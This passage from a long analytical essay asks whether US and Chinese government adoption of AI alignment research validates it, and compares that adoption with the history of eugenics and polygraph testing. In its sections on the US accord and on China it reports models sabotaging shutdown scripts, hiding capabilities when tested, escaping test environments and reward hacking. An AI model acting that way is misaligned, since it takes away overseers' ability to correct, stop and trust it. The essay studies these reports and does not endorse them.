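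On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company took them offline until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. If so, Trump's officials had gone further than Biden's, who had required companies to report their tests but had not stopped a release.

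These events count against the capture theory. A government hostile to the supposed captors returned to a similar policy, and one of the industry's most powerful figures lobbied against it. Anthropic, which Cruz had named among the beneficiaries of Biden's order, suffered most. Self-interest may still have played a part in 2023, but the officials of 2026 evidently wanted to see models before release without Open Philanthropy's help.

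### Why testing came back

The main cause in the spring was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). This mattered because Wiles coordinated AI policy across the government, as The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports. Goldman notes that officials talked mostly about immediate threats to national security, and much less about existential dangers than Biden's officials had.

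Fear of Mythos does not depend on any claim from alignment research. A thief using a model to break into a bank wants it to follow instructions reliably, so a perfectly obedient Mythos would be just as dangerous. Officials would have had the same reason to inspect it even if every prediction about models gaming their grading had been wrong, so the June order is almost no evidence for those predictions.

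Politics and personal dislike also played a part, particularly in the export controls. The White House said it first threatened the controls after learning that Anthropic had given an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also describes a poor relationship between the two sides, who one source said "just speak in different languages". The final trigger was a report by Amazon researchers about what Anthropic's Fable 5 could do. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted, because other models had similar abilities.

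Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked for the British taskforce and served as a US science envoy, called the administration's change of course "a 180". But she worried that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". In September the White House gave her some reason for concern by asking companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them.

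The accord Trump signed with leading AI companies on 29 September is more relevant to alignment research. It followed a series of reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, including incidents at OpenAI. In these cases the danger came from models doing things nobody had asked them to do, as alignment researchers had predicted. Trump's officials had dismissed this kind of worry for more than a year, so we can learn more from their change of mind than from the agreement of officials who already believed in the danger.

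Even so, the accord is a modest endorsement. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments imply that models may misbehave and that someone should check for it, but not that current training methods work, let alone that they would control a much more capable system.

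Alignment research had more influence on how the government responded than on its decision to act. When Mythos alarmed the White House, officials already had a testing centre, experienced staff and agreements with companies, largely because Biden's administration had put them in place with the network's help. The two presidents' policies are therefore alike partly because the later administration inherited these resources, so we can't treat the similarity as two governments reaching the same conclusion separately.

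Outside the network, support for the centre has grown. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers it underfunded, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But the administration has not made the centre more independent or resumed publishing its results. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping the promises they made in the accord.

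## China's government, universities and companies

China looks like the adopter most likely to be independent. No Horizon fellows work in its ministries, its leading companies compete with the American ones, and its state media are openly suspicious of Anthropic's warnings. If Chinese officials and engineers concluded on their own that AI might escape human control, their agreement would be stronger validation than agreement from another Western institute.

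Chinese adoption of alignment research is hard to judge because the word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. A Chinese "AI safety" document may therefore deal with cyberattacks, political content or a model that nobody can stop. They find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that these political requirements increasingly appear in technical standards, where a departure from the Party's narrative counts as a security risk.

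Companies use much the same techniques to train a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects as to train it to be honest. Censorship therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to want obedient models even if no model would ever resist control. The relevant subject here is the narrower one of loss of control, in which operators can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

### Official documents on loss of control

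TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 described a loss-of-control scenario in the first edition, in which future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In the 2025 edition, it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

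By 2024 nobody had observed such a sequence of events, but Western alignment researchers had been describing it for more than a decade. The first edition therefore shows that its drafters took the argument seriously, though they had no way to test it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) relies more on events. One passage describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. It also describes models that recognized they were being tested and hid their actions or capabilities, and models that escaped isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

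These cases appear to be American. The first closely resembles a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script. The last matches the break-in at Hugging Face. TC260 cites only unnamed "industry reports". The committee had much better evidence than in 2024, but a good part of it seems to have come from the companies and testers whose conclusions an independent adopter would ideally check.

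The framework also covers more than control. Its list of risks inherent in AI includes models that deceive their testers, biased training data, leaks of personal information and foreign export controls on chips. The drafters call promoting AI development the first priority.

None of the three editions is binding, although TC260 can turn such documents into standards quickly. It published a draft list of standards four months after the first edition. But the standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as already in effect concern labels on AI-generated content, which don't help keep a model under control. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that are more relevant to controlling models. They require developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and they leave final decisions to users.

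On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering systems from development to deployment. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of the coverage, found no timetable. So far the promise has not required the government or the companies to give anything up.

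A less prominent document, from a major state-affiliated think tank, shows more independence. In it, the think tank acknowledged that very general AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. This is reported in *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and covers Chinese developments in English. If the think tank had been repeating Western alignment researchers, it probably wouldn't have ranked their main concern so low.

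### An association for meetings abroad

China's counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of Chinese institutions launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that it was a coalition of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua University, and that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It showed few signs of testing models itself, though several of its members test them.

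The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind the association are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. Other countries were founding safety institutes, and China needed a body to represent it at the meetings. The mimetic change that DiMaggio and Powell described would also produce such an association.

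The association's history is also connected to the original patrons. Chinese interest began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues argue that the British summit at Bletchley Park and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, both in 2023, then helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy. Prominent Chinese scientists signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, organised it.

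### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

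*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Its key term, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

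The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and 青原 cites no model, incident or study to support it. Much of the rest is about diplomacy. The author accuses unnamed countries of using export controls and exclusive clubs to divide the AI industry, and complains that poorer countries have too little say in the rules. The author wants governments to start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These would be strange priorities for someone who thought human survival was at stake soon, though the author argues that rival states have to build trust before they can tackle anything harder.

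Sheehan's reading concerns the journal's authority, which is useful for predicting policy. We can infer from it that Party theorists may now discuss the danger in public, but not whether anyone at the journal examined the evidence. A Party journal also has no training logs to examine, as an engineer would.

### What Chinese researchers test and publish

Chinese laboratories can examine models directly, so their results deserve more weight. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study summarised by Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Its findings were similar to those of Western laboratories, even though it operates under a very different political system.

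The laboratory used a framework it had written with Concordia AI, which sets two kinds of limit. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning of danger, and crossing a red line means the model poses a risk that developers should not accept. None of the models crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for strategic deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models crossed it.

This replication is useful but only partly independent. The laboratory took its list of dangers largely from the international discussion, and similar tests on similar models tend to give similar results. The researchers could still have found nothing, and they did report that most models stayed below the warning level for deception. Clark also has a stake in the comparison, since his company would like China to share its worries.

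State-backed testers have since moved in the same direction. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and models' self-awareness to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its original tests had concentrated on harmful content, attacks and applications. CAICT's tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Readers usually can't tell which models did badly, so the companies that made them face little public pressure to improve.

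The volume of research is harder to measure. In May 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models and identified 11 key research groups. Work on alignment had moved beyond improving RLHF to subjects such as aligning several interacting AI systems. Researchers were also testing models for power-seeking, but did less interpretability work on frontier models.

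Fifteen a month is about 180 a year, but the count is two and a half years old and almost certainly too low now. More recent evidence is more informative about topics than numbers. In early 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered Chinese papers on superalignment, the subject of OpenAI's disbanded team, so at least some Chinese researchers now work on future methods as well as present ones.

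In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, according to its risk monitor, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated (*AI Safety in China*). By August the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, though Concordia had just released a new version of it, which may account for some of the increase.

### Promises, loopholes and hacking scores

Zhipu AI signed a safety pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and leading Chinese developers made similar joint commitments that December. Thirteen companies made further commitments on AI agents in February 2026. As with the Western pledges, signing required very little of the companies. DeepSeek published some safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in Nature in 2025, but published results for individual companies remain uncommon.

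DeepSeek supplied much better evidence, almost in passing, in its first paper on R1 in January 2025. It had found that neural networks used as graders were prone to reward hacking, the usual term for models gaming their grading. Retraining the graders would also have taken more resources and complicated the process. DeepSeek therefore relied on verifiable rewards when training the model to reason.

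This observation supports the problem claim because DeepSeek was trying to build a capable model cheaply and had no interest in showing that Western alignment researchers were right. It knew their standard term, reward hacking, but it could see the failure in its own training runs and changed its method as a result. The change also saved money, so it was not costly adoption, but it is probably stronger evidence that the failure is real than any number of official statements.

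Chinese models have also misbehaved when outsiders tested them. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British AI Security Institute test environment in August 2026. No early donor to the field had any obvious influence on how Moonshot trained it. The case makes it less likely that the breakouts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reflect something peculiar to those companies or to how they describe their products, although the tester belonged to the familiar network.

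Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used to train its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it or reliably add safeguards.

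The loss was modest. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web, so the score would have risen by 57.5 points without the precautions. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain, and still released a model that was far better at hacking than the previous one.

Whether this counts as adopting alignment research is also doubtful. As with American officials' fear of Mythos, the danger is an obedient model in the wrong hands, so removing its hacking skills is ordinary misuse prevention. Moonshot had another reason to be careful, because a week earlier the government had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The company may have acted entirely from conscience, but its decision is weak evidence on whether alignment research is sound.

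### Who meets whom

Chinese and Western researchers have clear connections. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai describes a "Shanghai Consensus" that leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed at a meeting alongside the conference, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety that began in 2023. The consensus calls for red lines and for AI that is safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials the week of the conference.

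A year later, Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai brought together Yoshua Bengio; Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory; and Xue Lan, a government adviser and one of CnAISDA's main figures. China nominated a representative to the panel that advised on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), to which Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng contributed. Bengio also advises the British institute and helped lead the drafting of the European code. So the same few people appear in three supposedly separate cases of government adoption.

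It is unclear who funds Concordia AI or the dialogues, so their link to the original patrons is less certain than that of RAND or Horizon. The clearest connection is through people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, including Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (彭 and 曾 (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Zeng had his own expertise and reasons for concern, but he was also familiar with the Western debate.

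### Judgement, transmission or politics

Chinese authors generally present their interest as a response to the technology. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the 2025 framework had brought AI's existential risks, such as uncontrollable behaviour and weapons of mass destruction, into policy. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai laboratory called the framework's focus on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang listed national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as the things to protect. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that self-improving systems could escape control.

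People inside the companies can sound quite different. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his specialist programming within a year. Liu fears a future in which a few companies own the best AI and everyone else gets much weaker AI. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him, and he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share them. His fear is serious, but it concerns who will control AI rather than whether anyone can control it.

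jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies increasingly believe in general AI but not in superintelligence. That would explain why their engineers worry about graders, hackers and jobs more than about extinction. On the other hand, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Either they don't share Zheng's fear or they consider the race more pressing.

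Political motives explain much of what the government has done. A ruling party that insists on controlling information will want to control AI too, and Sheehan and Singer observe that AI which escapes human control also escapes the Party's. Xi Jinping's demand that AI "always remain under human control" would therefore be about as likely if alignment researchers were wrong as if they were right, so it is almost no evidence either way. Such language is also useful abroad. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to set the rules for AI now that Chinese models are catching up with American ones.

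The government's response to proposals for restraint fits this explanation. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Amodei and other American executives called for slower development, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media described it as a "Cold War playbook". Weeks later, Xi repeated in Washington that people must keep control of AI, but neither he nor Trump agreed to slow development. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing more immediately fears that people will use AI to tear society apart.

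Diplomacy can't be the whole explanation, though. TC260 released the 2025 framework at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that Chinese officials and developers were its main audience. Official research bodies, institutes and companies drafted the latest edition as well, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The detailed technical guidance for Chinese engineers would also be unusual if the only aim were to impress foreigners.

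Transmission from abroad best explains the scenarios in the early documents and the existence of CnAISDA, because both the ideas and the institutional model arrived before Chinese officials had failures of their own to study. That weakens the argument that China reached the same conclusions independently. But Chinese organizations have done more than repeat those conclusions. The Shanghai laboratory tested the claims on actual models, the state think tank disagreed about priorities, and DeepSeek, while trying to do something else, found a failure that alignment researchers had predicted.

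Chinese adoption therefore adds evidence that models learn to game their grading and sometimes evade controls, but almost nothing to the case for future methods. TC260 lists inadequate alignment during training among the reasons that models' safety mechanisms are unreliable, and proposes no technique that would work on a superintelligence. The planning agency's standards could be better evidence of how seriously the government takes the danger. If they require companies to hold back a model that fails a test of control while an American rival is ahead, the government will have given up something it clearly values.

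## Eugenics: a donor-built science that governments wrote into law

Governments and AI companies adopted alignment research too recently for anyone to know whether they judged it well. Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, is an older case whose outcome is known. Private donors paid for much of the American research, the researchers helped write laws, and legislatures with very different politics passed them between 1907 and 1937. Scientists have since rejected the claims behind those laws, so anyone who took the spread of the laws as proof that the science was sound would have been wrong.

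### An office that supplied the data, the law and the witness

The biologist Charles Davenport persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which opened on 1 October 1910. According to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, an account from the office's last days, Harriman also worked out its policy. She then gave the office, with a $500,000 endowment, to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation, which took over in January 1918. The office's eminent supervisors included the inventor Alexander Graham Bell as chairman, the economist Irving Fisher and a leading pathologist from Johns Hopkins, according to *To the Rescue* (1915), an admiring article.

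The office's field workers visited families and recorded traits such as alcoholism, criminality and "feeblemindedness", a loose label for low intelligence. Researchers drew up family trees from these records and attributed the traits to single genes. Much of the information was gossip. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) quotes a field worker's description of a man dead for almost fifty years, based on the memories of a few old settlers, who recalled a silly old fellow who drank and stole sheep. Davenport attributed the careers of naval officers to a gene for "thalassophilia", or love of the sea, overlooking the influence of seafaring fathers on their sons.

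Harry Laughlin, who ran the office from day to day, testified to Congress that southern and eastern Europeans were over-represented in American prisons. He had compared prisoners counted in 1921 with the census of 1910, taken before many of the immigrants arrived. Joseph Gilman of the University of Pittsburgh published this and other faults in 1924. That year Congress severely restricted immigration from those regions. Allen writes in *Flaws in Eugenics Research* that Laughlin's figures provided the supposed scientific basis for the restrictions.

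The office did not start the sterilisation laws. Indiana passed the first in 1907, and Washington, California and Connecticut followed in 1909 (*Progress in Sterilization Legislation*, 1913). But according to Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's Model Law*, state courts struck down several early laws, and others were too confusing to use. Laughlin therefore drafted a model statute that he hoped would survive in court. He published it in *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (1922) through a laboratory of Chicago's municipal court. The title page lists Laughlin as the laboratory's "Eugenics Associate", so this was not an endorsement by an outside public body.

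Virginia based its 1924 law largely on the model and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, as the test case. American Heritage reports that Laughlin, in an expert opinion, called the chance that her supposed feeblemindedness was not hereditary "exceptionally remote". The Supreme Court upheld the law in May 1927. The judges took their claim about heredity from the law itself. Their opinion, reproduced in DNALC's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (1)*, repeats the act's assertion that "experience has shown" the importance of heredity in insanity and "imbecility".

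They also heard no real opposition. According to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, Buck's lawyer conspired with the institution's lawyer to make sure the law survived. Buck's diagnosis of feeblemindedness was false. She had become pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her daughter Vivian, whom the authorities also deemed feebleminded, later made the school honour roll.

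According to Cohen's *Imbeciles*, Laughlin announced that the ruling had ended sterilisation's "experimental period". But the court had decided only that states were allowed to sterilise people, not whether doing so would reduce feeblemindedness. Thirty-one states eventually had programmes, and Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* notes that they often copied Virginia's wording because the court had approved it. A legislature could do this out of legal caution, without having any opinion about heredity. Estimates of the number of Americans sterilised range from just over 64,000 to almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California.

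### Many countries, few judgements

Germany's 1933 sterilisation law borrowed from Laughlin's model, and the Nazi government used the law to sterilise more than 350,000 people. Laughlin proudly published a translation of it. Denmark passed a preliminary law in 1929, followed by Norway and Sweden in 1934, Finland in 1935 and Iceland in 1937.

These countries influenced each other. Saura (2020) reports in *Race biology* that the Finnish government had the Danish law in mind when it set up a committee on sterilisation. Campaigners from Denmark and Norway belonged to the same international eugenics committee in London. One of them, the Norwegian pharmacist Jon Alfred Mjøen, edited a journal whose board included Davenport, as well as the president of Britain's Eugenics Society and the founder of Germany's. Sweden opened a state institute for race biology in 1922, and Germany used it as the model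 for an institute in Berlin five years later. The formula for correlated adopters therefore implies that each further country added very little evidence.

An observer could easily have mistaken the adopters' political variety for independent confirmation of eugenics. Swedish Social Democrats and Conservatives both backed the institute. In Denmark, the Social Democrat Karl Kristian Steincke believed that a welfare state would be affordable only if the government controlled reproduction. A German National Socialist and a Danish social reformer had little else in common, but both could use the doctrine whether or not it was true. As Boaz Miller argues about consensus, different biases can push people towards the same error.

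Mjøen's career illustrates how little the quality of the science mattered. The geneticists Kristine Bonnevie and Otto Lous Mohr attacked his ideas as unsound and kept him out of their society for genetic research. Norwegian legislators still used his ideas as groundwork for the law, which they passed almost unanimously.

Britain, where the eugenics movement began, rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in July 1931, by 167 votes to 89 in Parliament, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026). The vote followed one of the fullest public debates about whether sterilisation would work, but a list of countries with sterilisation laws would leave it out.

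### Twenty-two generations

Much of that argument was about a calculation that Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, had published in 1917. Punnett supported eugenics and, like most geneticists of the time, assumed that a recessive gene caused feeblemindedness. On that assumption, everyone has two copies of the gene, and only people with two faulty copies are affected. People with one faulty copy are healthy carriers who can pass it on.

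Let *q* be the proportion of all copies that are faulty. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, a proportion *q*² of them are affected and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. Now suppose that the state prevents every affected person from having children. Only carriers then pass on faulty copies, and the proportion in the next generation is

*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q*/(1 + *q*)

Repeating this step gives the proportion after *n* generations:

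*q*ₙ = *q*/(1 + *nq*)

In other words, 1/*q* rises by one each generation. If 1 person in 100 is affected, *q* is 0.1 and 1/*q* is 10. If 1 in 1,000 is affected, *q* is about 0.032 and 1/*q* is about 32. Reducing the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 22 generations, and each further tenfold reduction takes roughly three times as long as the last.

| People affected | Carriers for each affected person | Generations until a tenfold reduction |
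|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61 | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 198 | 216 |

Progress slows because, as the trait becomes rarer, a larger share of the faulty copies is in healthy people, whom the policy does not affect. The three reductions take 306 generations in total, and Punnett concluded that it would take "about 8000 years" to make real progress in eliminating the trait, according to *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025). Penrose (1946), who held the chair of eugenics at University College London, made the same objection to popular eugenics in his inaugural lecture. He said that healthy carriers maintain such genes almost entirely by themselves.

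Ronald Fisher, one of the best statisticians of the century and a committed eugenicist, replied in 1924 without disputing Punnett's algebra. He pointed out that, on the same assumptions, the number of affected people would fall by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three. The formula gives the same one-generation result, with *q* falling from 0.1 to 0.091 and the proportion affected from 1% to 0.83%. Fisher added that affected people tended to have children with each other, which would make sterilisation work faster than Punnett had calculated.

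Both men were right about what followed from the assumptions. The arithmetic refuted promises to eliminate feeblemindedness soon, but it could not settle the moral question of whether a 17% reduction could justify sterilising people. The reduction itself depended on the assumption that one recessive gene caused feeblemindedness.

Asylum doctors had some evidence about this assumption. If it had been correct, and affected people had as many children as anyone else, 19% of them would have had at least one affected parent. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold put the real figure for certified patients at about 5%, and called Fisher's estimate an "absurdity". The gap doesn't disprove the single-gene theory, because affected people may have had fewer children and doctors may never have certified some of the parents. But on Tredgold's figure, sterilisation could reduce the number of patients by only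 5% in a generation, and a voluntary scheme would achieve less.

The Eugenics Society had distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president asked him for another pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. By October 1930, after criticism from Tredgold and others, Fisher complained that most or all of the campaign committee would be afraid to mention his figure. The society left the figure, its best scientific argument, out of the next edition of its main pamphlet but did not change its conclusion. After losing the vote in Parliament, it argued instead that poor people should have the same access to the operation as rich people.

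Punnett's influence is even harder to see in the laws abroad. The US Supreme Court ruled ten years after he published, and Germany and the Nordic countries passed their laws even later.

### The critics and the Carnegie review

Plenty of other criticism was in print before the Supreme Court ruled, and legislators could have found it. David Heron, who worked at a eugenics laboratory in London, wrote in 1913 that Davenport and his colleagues had collected data with a "decided bias" and presented it with "extraordinary carelessness". The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed traits were inherited when they should have been investigating whether they were. In 1925 Thomas Hunt Morgan, a leading geneticist, called it extravagant to attribute something as poorly defined as feeblemindedness to a single gene.

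But an outsider would have struggled to tell which experts to believe. Geneticists were divided, and some of them testified in favour of sterilisation. Their professional bodies did not always help outsiders judge. In 1934 a member of Britain's Genetical Society, alarmed by a Nazi official's definition of a Jew, proposed that its committee be free to comment on claims about heredity in the press. The members present rejected the proposal by ten to five. The society's president, J. B. S. Haldane, despised Nazi race theory but feared that a protest would split the society. Outsiders could easily have mistaken its silence for agreement.

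The Carnegie Institution eventually asked outside scientists to examine its own office. Allen dates their visits to 1930 and 1937, while other accounts put the decisive review in 1935. The visitors first objected to the field workers' subjective judgements. The visitors' later report described a "futile system for indexing" records that would probably never be of value. They found that even eye colour was nearly worthless as data when an untrained observer had recorded it. In 1936 a committee of American neurologists also rejected the work of Davenport's school. The institution closed the office on 31 December 1939.

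The donor deserves credit for commissioning a hostile review and acting on it. But Heron had published his criticism before the institution took over the office and funded it for more than twenty years. The closure was not a purely scientific decision either, since Davenport had retired and Laughlin was in poor health.

The laws lasted much longer. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* reports that Utah sterilised 830 people between 1925 and 1974, including 125 from 1941 to 1943. Virginia repealed its act in 1974, according to the University of Vermont, and North Carolina's programme continued until 1977. Finland, where officials had seldom enforced the 1935 law, passed a stricter one in 1951. By then, Saura writes, geneticists had largely abandoned eugenics. Finland, Sweden and Norway repealed their laws only in the 1970s.

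A law stays in force until legislators repeal it, whereas a donor can close an office by ending its funding. Sterilisation also made mistaken diagnoses harder to detect. Vivian Buck's school reports are evidence against her mother's diagnosis, and they exist only because Vivian was born before her mother was sterilised. There could be no such evidence for people sterilised before they had children.

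### Where the comparison with alignment research fails

Eugenics resembles alignment research mainly in how it reached governments. In both cases, donors paid specialists, the specialists offered officials drafts and advice, and other governments copied the resulting policies. RAND's reported drafting for Biden's executive order is a milder version of what Laughlin did for Virginia.

Eugenics and alignment research differ much more in substance. Governments used eugenics to justify sterilising people who could not refuse, and the operation was permanent. Rules based on alignment research apply mostly to large companies, which can lobby, sue or refuse to sign voluntary ones, so bad rules for AI are more likely to meet effective opposition than bad rules for asylum patients were. The aims also differ. Forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if Davenport had been right about every gene,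 whereas few people object to making AI systems do what their users intend. If alignment research turns out to be unsound, the main harms will be wasted effort and false confidence, though false confidence about a very powerful system could be disastrous.

The evidence for alignment research is also better than the evidence for eugenics was, at least for claims about present models. The British institute could run the same hacking exercise 122 times, while nobody could rerun the life of a man who had been dead for fifty years. Claims about future methods are more like those of eugenics, because nobody can yet test a method on a superintelligence, just as a legislator who voted for a policy with a payoff 22 generations away would never learn whether it had worked.

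Alignment researchers are unusually open about their doubts. The head of alignment science at Anthropic says there is no plan for superintelligence, and it is hard to imagine Laughlin telling Congress anything similar. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because the eugenicists Heron and Punnett also published damaging criticism. In a 1928 article, Davenport acknowledged that heredity and environment probably both contributed to crime, then spent the rest of the article on heredity. Admitting a limitation does little good if the work then ignores it. The alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study were also mostly candid, but they cited no outside checks.

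### What one failure can prove

Courts, eminent scientists, and governments of both left and right adopted eugenics, although its central claims were false. Governments could therefore adopt unsound research again.

We can't estimate that probability from eugenics, which people discuss because it failed. Anyone who searches history for donor-built sciences that misled governments will find a failure rate of 100%, whatever the true rate. A fair estimate would need a list of fields that donors built and governments adopted, chosen without regard to how they turned out and including the successes that nobody now thinks of as controversial.

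The donors who supported eugenics also paid for good science. Oscar Riddle, who discovered the hormone prolactin, worked for more than thirty years at the Carnegie Institution's other Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, which Davenport also directed. Riddle criticised eugenicists for neglecting the environment. In London, the Eugenics Society gave the young Fisher £100 a year and the use of its library. He wrote several important early papers in the Society's offices, including one from 1918 that became a classic of genetics.

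## Lie detectors, forensic hair comparison and weather forecasts

A single failure such as eugenics can't show what observers should have looked for at the time, so it helps to compare failures with a success. American security agencies adopted the polygraph, and American courts accepted microscopic hair comparison, before anyone had shown that either was accurate enough for the job. The US government began issuing computer weather forecasts in 1955, when they were no better than human forecasts, but the computer forecasts later became very good. Like eugenics, these cases are well known because of how they turned out, so we can't use them to estimate how often early adoption goes wrong.

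### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Fear of being caught can change these responses, but so can a truthful person's fear of being disbelieved. The great majority of US police departments used the test to vet job applicants, according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. Security agencies used it to decide who could see secrets. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was free to decide whether to test its staff until October 1999, when Congress made testing a requirement and extended the programme to 13,000 people (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

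The National Research Council based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which volunteers had little to lose by failing the test. The Council concluded that in such cases the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. An employee who is asked whether she has ever revealed classified information may not know what counts.

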